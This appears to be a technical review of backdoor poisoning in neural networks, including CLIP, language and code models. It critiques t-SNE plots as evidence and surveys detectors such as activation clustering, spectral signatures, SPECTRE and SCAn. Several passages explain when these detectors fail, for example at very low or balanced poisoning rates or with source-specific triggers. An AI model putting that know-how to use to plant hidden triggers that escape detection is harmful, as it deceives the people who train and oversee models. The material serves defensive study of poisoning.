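*SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) studies a system in which many users jointly adapt CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. Each user trains only a short prompt, a list of numbers that goes before the class names, and CLIP's own weights stay fixed. Malicious users add faint noise to some of their images as a trigger. Khan and colleagues passed clean and triggered images from Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, through CLIP's image encoder and plotted its output, which has 512 numbers per image. The clean and triggered images formed clearly separate groups. The paper includes a similar plot for photographs of flowers.

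Khan and colleagues have better evidence for this separation than the plot. They trained a small neural network to distinguish clean from triggered features on Caltech-101, and it was more than 90% accurate on five other image datasets. But the encoder's weights never changed, so backdoor training can't have caused the separation, and an unattacked copy of CLIP would give the same plot for the same images. The plot therefore shows that this noise shifts CLIP's features consistently, partly because the attackers tune it to do so. It doesn't show whether training amplifies a trigger. The attack's success also varied much more than the detector's accuracy. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 94% on aircraft and only 16% on pets, yet the detector was more than 90% accurate on both.

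In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a clean and a backdoored ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used t-SNE to compare their features. They altered the weights by up to 10%, 20% or 30%, choosing the changes that most increased the loss on clean images, and plotted the features at each level with the target class in dark blue. As the alterations grew, the backdoored model assigned more images from every class to the target class. The clean model made fewer errors, and its errors didn't concentrate on that class.

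The comparison with a clean model makes this plot more informative than most. However, the plot shows how a backdoored model reacts to altered weights, and the test needs no triggered inputs, so it is not evidence that triggered inputs form a cluster. A simple count would also show the difference between the models more precisely. In a smaller experiment with four-layer networks, Xu and colleagues applied their full procedure and counted how many of 5,000 validation images each network assigned to the target class. The count was 3,607 for the backdoored network and 419 for the clean one.

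In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) plotted whole models. The 420 language models classified sentences, answered questions or found names in text, and about half had backdoors. For each model, Lyu inserted 62,599 candidate trigger phrases into a few clean texts and converted the resulting logits to log-probabilities. For sentence classification, this gave 32 numbers per phrase, or about two million per model.

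A t-SNE plot of these raw numbers showed no distinct groups. Lyu then reduced them to a short summary made of histograms and values at selected ranks, mostly near the extremes. A plot of these summaries made clean and backdoored models much easier to tell apart. Lyu also trained a detector on the summaries, and a plot of its internal features showed an even clearer separation.

The raw numbers must have contained the difference, because Lyu computed the summaries from them. It didn't show in the first plot, probably because a few informative values had little effect on distances calculated from two million numbers. The last plot shows the clearest separation but is the weakest evidence, because Lyu had trained the detector, TABDet, to separate models with known labels. A flexible enough classifier can separate its own training examples even when the labels are random. TABDet's score on a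 separate set of test models doesn't have this problem.

| Work | One dot | Numbers behind each dot | What separate colours would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | One image | Output of CLIP's fixed image encoder | The trigger shifts the features consistently |
| Xu and colleagues | One image | Features of a model with altered weights | The images still fall into distinct classes |
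| Lyu | One language model | Logits for thousands of candidate phrases | Backdoored models react differently from clean ones |

### When t-SNE shows clusters, and when it misses them

Two mathematical results support t-SNE in one direction, by showing that clear enough clusters in the data will appear in the plot. In *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) assumed that, in a dataset of n points, any two points in the same cluster of size m have a similarity Pᵢⱼ of at least 1/(10nm). They proved that each cluster in the plot then shrinks exponentially fast until it is smaller than a fixed size, provided the dots start close together and the user chooses suitable settings.

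*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) puts conditions directly on the distances between points. Each cluster has a value b such that every point has at least 51% of the cluster within a squared distance of b. No two points in the cluster can have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ), which keeps the cluster roughly round. Points in different clusters must have a squared distance of at least b(1 + γ log n), where n is the number of points and b is the larger of the two clusters' values. Clusters with more uneven internal distances need a larger γ, and so a wider gap. With γ = 1 and 1,000 points, the squared distance between clusters must be at least about 8b.

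Their result also requires each cluster to have at least a tenth of the average cluster size, and poisoned images can be too few to meet this requirement. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the target class has 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images. The average is 2,750, so each group needs at least 275 images, and the poisoned group is large enough. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, there are only 50 poisoned images and the minimum is about 253, so the guarantee doesn't apply, however far the poisoned images are from the clean ones.

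Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* that real data often fail the other conditions too. In a standard test with two interlocking crescents, 92% of the pairs fell below Linderman and Steinerberger's minimum, because points at opposite ends of a crescent aren't neighbours. In a set of handwritten digits, 48% of the pairs fell below it. Even a digit dataset from Linderman and Steinerberger's own paper failed the condition. All seven datasets that Yang and colleagues checked failed Arora and colleagues' separation condition, for values of γ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰.

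If a condition fails, t-SNE is no longer guaranteed to show the clusters, though it still may. But Yang and colleagues also found five datasets on which it didn't, including sensor readings from the space shuttle, radar profiles of forests and simulated particle collisions. When the researchers sorted the points by known cluster, similar pairs were concentrated within clusters, so the data did contain clusters. The t-SNE plots showed three of the datasets as a single diamond full of small fragments, one as a ball and one as a "hairball".

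On the three smallest datasets, they tried perplexities from 10 to 150, different tails for the distribution t-SNE uses in the low-dimensional map, and better optimisers. None helped. The better optimisers often reached a lower divergence without showing the clusters, while a different visualisation method showed them clearly at a higher divergence. This suggests that the problem is the objective t-SNE minimises, and running it longer wouldn't fix it.

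A plot in which triggered and clean inputs mix is therefore weak evidence that their features mix. Lyu's first plot is an example with backdoored models. However, Yang and colleagues used large datasets, with between 58,000 and 11 million points. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, and t-SNE may fail in this way less often at that size.

### The same picture from different data

Most backdoor papers rely on inferring clusters in the features from separate groups of points in a t-SNE plot. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that such a plot can't show how strong the clusters in the data are.

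They measured the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and b its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A dataset's silhouette score is the average of its points' scores. It is near 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, near 0 when they hardly differ, and negative when points tend to be closer to another cluster than to their own.

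Suppose clean and triggered inputs form two equal groups. Any two inputs in the same group have a squared distance of 1, and any two in different groups have a squared distance of 3. The silhouette score is (√3 − 1)/√3, or about 0.42. Adding 100 to every squared distance lowers the score to (√103 − √101)/√103, or about 0.01.

| Squared distance within groups | Squared distance between groups | Actual distances | Silhouette score |
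|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 and 1.73 | 0.42 |
| 101 | 103 | 10.05 and 10.15 | 0.01 |

In the second dataset, two inputs from different groups are only 1% further apart than two from the same group. Yet t-SNE draws exactly the same picture, given the same perplexity and starting positions. The extra 100 in each squared distance multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator of p(j | i) by exp(−100/2σᵢ²), so this factor cancels. The neighbour probabilities are therefore the same, and the rest of the method uses only these probabilities.

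Bergam and colleagues proved that for nearly any dataset with clusters, there is another with the same possible t-SNE plots but a silhouette score that is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's. Even a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score close to 0. They also built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 cells with 50 measurements each. The order of each cell's neighbours was unchanged, and the two datasets' plots were almost indistinguishable.

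Adding 100 to every squared distance is equivalent to moving each input by √50 in its own direction, at right angles to all the others, because the squared distance between any two inputs then rises by 50 + 50. Something similar can happen in a layer with thousands of features, because every photograph has its own background, lighting and pose. A trigger might then add a small shift, shared by all triggered inputs, to much larger individual differences. In that case, t-SNE filters out the individual differences and plots the shift.

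This filtering can be useful, and Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove high-dimensional noise. In the second dataset above, the groups still differ by √2 along one direction, so a linear probe that found this direction could separate them perfectly. The islands therefore reflect a real difference, but a detector that relies on distances needs that difference to be large compared with the variation among clean inputs, and the islands don't show that it is.

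### Small changes, single points and outliers

Nearly identical data can also produce very different t-SNE plots. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all equally far apart and so had no structure. They obtained plots with strikingly different shapes by changing the squared distances by no more than 1%. They also proved that any plot t-SNE can produce can come from points that are almost equally far apart.

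They chose those changes deliberately, and ordinary noise would have a less dramatic effect. Still, distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so features from a wide layer may be close to this unstable case. Wattenberg and colleagues had already warned in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016) that clusters can appear in plots of random data, and that the sizes of clusters and the distances between them may mean nothing.

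Adding one point to a dataset can make real clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two separate clusters. When they added a single point at the average of all the others, the separation disappeared. The same happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points. In the example with squared distances of 1 and 3, a point at the average has a squared distance of 1 − 1/(2n) from every other point, so it is slightly nearer to each point than any other member of that point's group is. At a perplexity of 1, every original point has the added point as its only neighbour, and t-SNE can no longer distinguish clustered data from unclustered data.

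A perplexity of 1 is extreme, but similar damage occurred at normal settings in the experiments. Adding 220 points to a dataset of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics halved the topics' silhouette score in the t-SNE plot. The researchers placed these points deliberately, and ordinary inputs seem unlikely to land in such damaging positions. This failure is therefore probably uncommon, but it is still a reason to distrust the absence of clusters in a plot.

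The treatment of outliers is a more practical problem, because a rare triggered input may well be an outlier. t-SNE makes each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, however far away its nearest neighbour is. An outlier therefore has neighbours like any other point, and t-SNE draws it near them. Bergam and colleagues proved that, for large datasets, a finished t-SNE plot cannot separate a single point from the rest by much more than 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width.

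Their example with financial transactions resembles the backdoor problem. They plotted 5,050 records, 50 of them fraudulent, which is the same proportion as 50 poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean ones. Principal component analysis (PCA), which plots data along the directions in which they vary most, kept most of the fraudulent records separate, while t-SNE mixed them with the legitimate ones.

Poisoned images may separate more clearly in a t-SNE plot than frauds do, because they share a trigger and can be each other's neighbours. But this depends on the perplexity. With a perplexity of 30 and only 20 triggered inputs, each triggered input has at most 19 triggered neighbours, so t-SNE must assign some of its neighbour probability to clean inputs. This pulls the two groups together in the plot even if they are far apart in feature space.

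### Choices that make a plot look better

Researchers colour the points in a backdoor plot according to which inputs have the trigger. t-SNE doesn't use this information, and a defender doesn't have it. When triggered and clean inputs sit at opposite ends of one long cluster, the colours can make them look clearly separated, but without the colours nobody would know where to divide the cluster. Natural subgroups in a clean class, such as different speed-limit signs, can also form clusters, and a defender without the colours might mistake one for triggered inputs and delete it. Showing the plot without colours as well gives a fairer idea of what a defender could find.

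Researchers also sometimes poison far more of the training data than an attacker needs to. Xu and colleagues measured how this affects a simple patch trigger. They used a learned mask to separate the features that support the correct label from the rest, then calculated the model's loss when its last layer received only the rest.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images | Loss from the remaining features |
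|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.7% | 93.5% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 93.4% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 100% | 91.0% | 2.06 |
| 50% | 99.97% | 77.8% | 4.27 |

The backdoor worked almost perfectly at 1% poisoning, when the loss from the remaining features was low. A model that treats all ten classes as equally likely has a loss of 2.3, so the loss at 10% may partly be due to the mask leaving little information. At 50%, the loss is well above 2.3, so the remaining features must push the model towards wrong answers. A plot of that model would probably show a much more obvious backdoor than a plot at 1%. An attacker would have little reason to poison so much of the data, especially as the drop in clean accuracy would attract attention.

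The mix of inputs in the plot can have a similar effect. If researchers plot 500 triggered and 500 clean images, each triggered image can easily have 30 triggered neighbours. If a defender's data contains only a handful of triggered inputs among thousands of clean ones, t-SNE would arrange it differently.

Whether a plot shows separation also depends on the layer. In the earlier road-sign example, a plot of the features would show a gap between stickered stop signs and clean speed-limit signs, but a plot of the logits would not. A single plot shows only the layer the researchers chose. In *FLARE*, Hou and colleagues plotted features layer by layer, so readers can compare the layers. Researchers can also choose among random seeds, for example by running t-SNE ten times and publishing the tidiest plot.

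Many plots also lack a clean model for comparison. A bright yellow square may shift the features even of a model that was never trained on poisoned samples. If triggered inputs also form a separate cluster in a clean model, the cluster shows that the square is easy to detect, not that the model has a backdoor. The fixed encoder in the experiment by Khan and colleagues illustrates this especially clearly.

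### What to report beside a plot

The simplest addition to a t-SNE plot is the silhouette score of the original feature vectors. The score has to come from these vectors rather than the plotted points because t-SNE can turn a score near 0 into one near 1. It would show the difference between the two datasets in the worked example.

A silhouette score can miss a small shift that all triggered inputs share, so it helps to also train a simple classifier, such as a linear probe, and report its errors on inputs it hasn't seen. Testing on held-out inputs is essential because, with 500 images and 4,096 features, a linear classifier can usually fit any division of the images into two groups, even a random one. Neither the clean nor the triggered version of a held-out image should appear in the training set, or the classifier might benefit from having seen the same photograph.

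The two measurements are more informative together than alone:

| Silhouette score | Linear probe on held-out inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Accurate | The groups form separate clusters, which a defender may be able to find without labels |
| Near 0 | Accurate | Triggered inputs share a shift that is small compared with the differences between individual inputs |
| Near 0 | No better than guessing | The features show no clear linear difference, and any islands may come from t-SNE |

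In the second case, a defender who has no triggered examples to train on may still fail to find the shift. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but detecting an unknown trigger is harder. Running the same measurements on a clean model shows how much of the difference comes from the backdoor.

A PCA plot is a useful addition to a t-SNE plot because it preserves outliers and large distances much better. However, 500 poisoned images among 5,500 at a distance D from the rest add only about 0.083D² to the variance, as in the earlier calculation for a split class. If clean images hardly vary in the direction of the gap, D has to be about 3.5 times the clean images' standard deviation in the direction where they vary most before PCA ranks the direction of the gap first. A smaller gap may not appear in a two-dimensional PCA plot at all, even if it separates the two groups perfectly.

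Readers also need the perplexity, the seed and the number of points in each group, and preferably plots for several perplexities and seeds. Islands that appear in all of these plots are less likely to be accidents of one run. However, this stability doesn't prove that the clusters are strong, since the two datasets in the worked example give identical plots at every perplexity and seed.

Many researchers use PCA to reduce the number of dimensions before running t-SNE. The added constant then no longer cancels exactly, but when Bergam and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points from two groups in 100 dimensions, they still found similar plots for data with very different silhouette scores.

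Most of these cautions also apply to UMAP, another popular method that arranges points by their neighbours. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the cell data and the impostor, the islands moved around but looked equally distinct. UMAP was just as unstable as t-SNE on points that were almost equally far apart. Adding a single point affected it less, although adding several could still change the shapes of the clusters considerably. t-SNE usually left outliers at the edge of a cluster, while UMAP tended to put them deep inside, where a few triggered inputs would be even harder to notice.

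## Experiments on poisoned training sets

A defender who controls the training can check each class with an algorithm, rather than by eye, for the split expected under the latent separability assumption. Researchers who test this approach know which samples they poisoned, so they can count how many the algorithm finds. They can also delete the samples it flags, train a new model on the rest, and see whether the backdoor still works.

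Two methods from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, are still in common use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models that many users train jointly, runs both and treats a sample as suspicious if either flags it. In tests, both methods range from nearly perfect to useless, and much of the difference comes from what share of the target class is poisoned.

### Activation clustering

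In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) took features from the penultimate layer and handled each class separately. They reduced each sample's features to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a method for finding directions that vary independently. They then ran two-means clustering, which places two centres to minimise the total squared distance from each sample to its nearest centre.

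The experiment on handwritten digits used the all-to-all backdoor from *BadNets*. With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering put 99.97% of samples in the right group. The all-to-all design did not hurt the clustering because each class still had one clean group and one poisoned group. On US traffic signs with the Post-it backdoor from *BadNets*, accuracy was 100% at poisoned shares of 15% and 33%. It was also 100% on film reviews, where 10% of the "negative" class were positive reviews ending in a made-up word.

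Clustering the raw digit images instead of the model's features was only 58.6% accurate at a poisoned share of 10%, so the features made a large difference. But at 33%, clustering the raw images was 90.8% accurate. Heavy poisoning can make a trigger fairly easy to find without any model, so success at such rates is weaker evidence about the features.

Two-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of deciding this.

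The most reliable way to check a suspect group for poisoning was to train a new model without it and see how that model labels the group. The test divides the number of samples that receive their training label by the number that receive the most common other label, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of poisoning. Across ten classes, poisoned groups had ratios between 0 and 0.13, and clean groups between 3.5 and 316. The method requires extra training, and it probably wouldn't work on clean-label backdoors, because the new model should give those samples their training label.

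Comparing the sizes of the two groups takes less computation. The most uneven clean class split 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poisoned samples split 85 to 15. But when 30% of the warning signs were poisoned, that class split 71 to 29, almost the same as the most uneven clean class.

The third way uses the silhouette score, with a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33, and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11. A threshold of 0.15 would catch seven of the ten poisoned classes with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.10 would catch eight, but would also flag three clean classes. The warning-sign class scored 0.09 with and without poisoned samples, although two-means had separated the poisoned samples from the clean ones perfectly.

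Chen and colleagues also found that the features of poisoned digits lay close to those of clean digits from the source class. They suggested that this is why the method works, since training requires the model to separate the source and target classes but not samples within a class. If so, much of the split comes from the poisoned samples' true class rather than from the trigger.

### Spectral signatures

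Tran and colleagues looked for a single direction in feature space instead of two groups. For each class, their method subtracts the average feature vector h̄ from every sample's features and finds the direction v in which the results vary most (the top singular vector). Each sample i then gets the score

sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

The defender deletes the samples with the highest scores from every class and trains again. The number deleted per class is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned samples the defender expects. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a defender who expects at most 500 poisoned images deletes 7,500, at least 7,000 of them clean. This did little harm to accuracy on clean images, which stayed between about 92% and 93% in the experiments.

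Tran and colleagues used a ResNet and eight pairs of source and target classes, such as aeroplanes labelled as birds. Each trigger was a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, in a random colour and position. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones in the target class. They reported these rates as 5% and 10%, relative to the clean images in that class, which is about 0.5% and 1% of the whole training set.

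With 500 poisoned images, the method never missed more than seven. With 250, it usually missed fewer than 15, but it missed 57 in one run. After retraining, the attack succeeded about as often as a clean model made the same mistake. The method used features from the second-to-last residual unit, near the end of the network, while *FLARE* combines features from many layers.

The singular values, which measure how much the features vary in each direction, show what the poisoned images changed:

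| Class | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats only | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

The largest value rose by 35% for birds and 85% for cats. In both cases, the new second and third values are close to the old first and second values. The poisoned images seem to have added one strong new direction, which pushed the existing ones down a place.

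### How large the gap has to be

Tran and colleagues also proved a lemma about how far apart the two groups must be. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, below one half, and let Δ be the difference between the average features of the clean and poisoned samples. Assume that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The method is then certain to separate them if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here, clean and poisoned samples "separate" if there is a threshold such that less than a fraction ε of the clean samples score above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples score below it. With ε at 10%, flagging the samples above the threshold gives a true positive rate above 90% and a false positive rate below 10%. Clean samples are nine times as common as poisoned ones, so almost half of the flagged samples could still be clean.

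The proof starts from the covariance of the mixed class:

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds variance along Δ. If Δ is long enough, the direction of greatest variance points roughly along Δ, so the scores in that direction reflect the gap. Chebyshev's inequality then limits how many samples can be on the wrong side of the threshold.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Chebyshev's inequality covers every distribution, including extreme ones. It guarantees that at least 90% of a group lies within 3.2σ of its average, while for a normal distribution 1.6σ is enough. The earlier PCA calculation gives a less cautious estimate, in which the gap becomes the top direction once ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² exceeds σ².

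| Poisoned share of the class | Gap that guarantees success | Gap needed to become the top direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ | 3.3σ |
| 5% | 11σ | 4.6σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ | 10σ |

Tran and colleagues' measurements fall between these two columns. They reported that the poisoned planes moved the average of the bird class by 6.2, and the poisoned cars moved the average of the cat class by 7.3. If each class had 500 poisoned images, as seems likely, the gaps between poisoned and clean images were about 68 and 81. The singular values imply that σ was about 17 for clean birds and 14 for clean cats, so the gaps were about 4σ and 5.6σ. The lemma guarantees success at that poisoned share only when the gap is at least about 8σ, but spectral signatures still worked well on CIFAR-10.

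A second version of the lemma, for a limited number of samples, requires a squared gap of 10σ²/ε, which is a gap of 10σ when 10% of the samples are poisoned. It also requires the number of samples, n, to be proportional to d log(n)/ε, where d is the number of features. With thousands of features and 5,000 images per class, few image experiments are likely to have enough samples.

### When the clusters overlap

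Two-means can fail for a similar reason. Separating a poisoned group reduces the total squared distance by ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² per sample, while cutting a bell-shaped clean group in half along its most variable direction reduces it by about 0.64σ². If the second reduction is larger, two-means tends to cut the clean group in half and leave poisoned samples in both halves. At a poisoned share of 1%, the second reduction is larger whenever the gap is below about 8σ.

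A well-known backdoor uses a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images as its trigger. Guo and colleagues report that two-means clustering can separate triggered from clean inputs perfectly when the trigger is easy to see, but not when it is a single, subtly altered pixel. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) used a trigger that slightly brightened one pixel, which is harder to see than the marks Tran and colleagues used. In the same paper, activation clustering was much less effective on difficult data than on digits and traffic signs.

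Poisoned samples can still be detectable when two-means fails. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes cluster impurity, a method that fits a Gaussian mixture to each class and uses a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters. The defender then blurs the images in each cluster. Blurring largely removes a one-pixel trigger, so the model then classifies most poisoned images correctly. Guo and colleagues give a true positive rate of 96% to 99% and a false positive rate below 0.5%. The blurring step relies on a tiny trigger, so it wouldn't work as well against a large sticker.

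### SPECTRE: removing the clean variation

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) argued in *SPECTRE* that spectral signatures often fail because the gap between poisoned and clean samples lies in a direction where clean samples vary little. Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the class is poisoned and lies 6 units from the clean samples along the second. The poisoned samples raise the variance in the second direction from 1 to about 2.7, but the variance in the first is 100, so spectral signatures use the first and miss the gap.

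If the defender divides each direction by its clean standard deviation, the variances become 1 and 2.7, and the second direction comes out on top. This rescaling is known as whitening:

h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂)

The average μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ have to describe only the clean samples, but the defender doesn't know which samples are clean. Using the covariance of the whole class would make the variance 1 in every direction, including the poisoned one. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which limits the influence of a small group of unusual samples.

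The robust estimator needs about d²/ε² samples. A class of 5,000 images with 4,096 features each is far too small, so SPECTRE first reduces the features to k dimensions. In the worst case for each setting, it removed none of the poisoned images with k fixed at 20, 4% with k fixed at 100, and at least 87% when it chose k automatically.

SPECTRE then scores samples along many directions at once, giving more weight to those with more leftover variance:

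score = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened features and I is the identity matrix. When α is 0, the score depends only on the length of h̃, and when α is very large, it depends only on the top direction. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4. In a one-pixel test with 500 poisoned images, this setting found all 500, while using only the top direction missed 118.

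They compared three methods on CIFAR-10, using trucks labelled as deer. The table gives the attack success rate after retraining.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Two-means | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Wave pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
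| Wave pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

With 125 images poisoned by a one-pixel trigger, the two older methods made the backdoor work better, probably because they deleted mostly clean images and so raised the proportion of poisoned ones. The comparison isn't entirely fair to clustering, though, because Hayase and colleagues chose which of the two clusters to delete from but then removed only a fixed number of its images at random, while a defender would normally delete the whole cluster.

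Spectral signatures also performed much worse on 250 images with a one-pixel trigger than in Tran and colleagues' own experiments with the same number of images. The networks were very similar, so the method seems quite sensitive to the choice of trigger and classes.

SPECTRE also found every poisoned image in nine clean-label tests. Spectral signatures found all the poisoned images in two of the three tests with 250, but at most 28 in any test with 125. Clean-label samples can therefore have distinctive features even though they belong to the target class. However, the attackers had also altered these images to make them harder to classify, so the trigger may not explain the whole difference. All of these tests predate the attacks Qi and colleagues designed to avoid forming clusters.

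### SCAn: comparing classes

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, used a small set of clean data to learn how much samples of the same class normally vary. Their detector, SCAn, treats each feature vector r as the sum of two parts:

r = μₜ + e

The first part, μₜ, is the same for every sample in class t. The second, e, is variation such as lighting and pose, and SCAn assumes it follows the same distribution in every class. This is plausible for datasets of faces or road signs, where the classes look broadly alike apart from their identity, but perhaps less so for datasets with classes as different as ships and frogs.

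SCAn estimates the covariance S of this variation from the clean data. For each class, it then tests whether two centres fit the features much better than one:

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)]

The sum is over all samples in the class, μ is the single centre, and μⱼ is the centre of the group that r belongs to. Multiplying by S⁻¹ has much the same effect as whitening in SPECTRE. Two centres also fit a clean class somewhat better than one, so SCAn flags a class only if its J is far from the median J of all classes.

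Tang and colleagues tested ordinary backdoors in 1,376 road-sign models and 320 CIFAR-10 models. Both SCAn and activation clustering caught 99.5% of the poisoned classes without flagging any clean ones. The researchers then tested source-specific backdoors, which they had designed to make poisoned and clean features more alike. To catch 95% of the poisoned classes, activation clustering had to flag 77.5% of the clean classes on road signs and 21.1% on CIFAR-10. SCAn had to flag 0.15% on road signs and none on CIFAR-10.

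Another of their experiments helps explain why the ordinary backdoors were so easy to find. They poisoned 200 images, all from one class of road sign, yet the trigger caused the model to assign 55% of images from all classes to the target class. When they added the trigger to random images that belonged to no class, the model assigned nearly 99% of them to the target. The trigger alone largely determined the output in these models, which fits the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. A source-specific backdoor requires the model to combine the trigger with the true class, so the features of triggered inputs depend more on the normal features.

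SCAn worked with a clean set only 0.3% the size of the full dataset, and tolerated up to 17% poisoned images in that set. Its main weakness is that it compares each class with the median. With a clean set of 1%, it started to miss poisoned classes with eight or more triggers that had different targets. If an attacker targets more than half of the classes, as in an all-to-all backdoor, a poisoned class looks normal. Activation clustering avoids this problem because it can judge each class separately.

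### When half of the class is poisoned

More poisoned data usually makes a backdoor easier to find, but only up to a point. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) tested spectral signatures and activation clustering, both from 2018, on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10. The trigger was a white square, and each setting was run five times. On the X-rays, activation clustering found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images at every poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, both methods failed at the highest rate.

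| Poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 | Poisoned share of target class | Attack success rate | Clustering, true positive rate | Spectral signatures, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 |

Tamang's version of clustering flags the smaller group only if it is at most 35% of the class. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the class contained 5,000 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, so the method flagged nothing.

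The same balance explains why spectral signatures failed. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and the clean and poisoned averages are a distance D apart, clean samples lie about εD from the class average and poisoned samples about (1 − ε)D. When ε is one half, these distances are equal. The two groups lie on opposite sides of the average, but the score squares each sample's offset and so removes the sign that distinguishes them. Even if the groups were perfectly separate in the features, the score would have been close to guessing.

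The lower AUROC at 5% is also less of a concern because Tamang ranked samples within each class and then pooled the ranks, so the top-ranked samples of every clean class lower the AUROC. Even a detector that ranked every poisoned image above every clean one in the target class would have had an AUROC of only about 0.96 at the 1% poisoning rate, 0.85 at 5% and 0.78 at 10%.

Tamang also ran both methods on clean data. Clustering flagged none of the clean X-rays, but in two of the five CIFAR-10 runs it flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images.

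### Code models

Spectral signatures have had more mixed results on models that work with program code. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, used models that write short summaries of Python functions. Without a defence, the backdoor made the models describe every function with a trigger as safe, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

Earlier studies of code usually scored samples along the top 10 directions instead of one, and deleted 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned. Le and colleagues also varied the number of directions from 1 to 50, took features from CodeBERT or CodeT5, and deleted 10% or 15% of the data. The table gives the attack success rate after retraining, first with the usual settings and then with the best ones.

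| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed piece of code | 0% → 0% | 98% → 28% | 100% → 42% |
| Varying piece of code | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 99% |
| Names adapted to each function | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 39% → 14% |

The best settings lowered the attack success rate in five of the nine cases, by 50 percentage points on average. However, Le and colleagues picked these settings after seeing the results, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the trigger. The figures therefore show more about how much the settings matter than about how well the method would work in practice.

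The best number of directions depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, using 10 or more directions left an average attack success rate of 11%, compared with 98% for one to three. This fits the estimate that a gap must be about 10σ for its direction to rank first at that rate. The direction of a smaller gap would rank lower, so a method would have to check more directions to find it. Le and colleagues recommend using fewer directions at higher poisoning rates, but the evidence is weak because the margins of error overlap widely. The average success rates were 76% and 82% at 5% poisoning, and 90% and 92% at 10%.

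They also questioned the common practice of judging a defence by the share of poisoned samples it removes. Across all settings, this share had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with how well the defence stopped the attack, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. The gap makes sense when poisoning rates differ, because missing a tenth of the poisoned samples leaves ten times as many behind at a rate of 10% as at 1%. But the gap was also large within single rates, which is harder to explain because the two measures should then rank defences almost identically.

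A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model, with 1% of the data poisoned. Using 50 directions instead of 10 lowered the attack success rate from 25% to 12.5% for adapted names and from 100% to 50% for varying code, but the rate stayed at 100% for fixed code. The share of clean data left after deletion hardly changed, and the round success rates suggest very few test examples, so the improvement may be partly chance.

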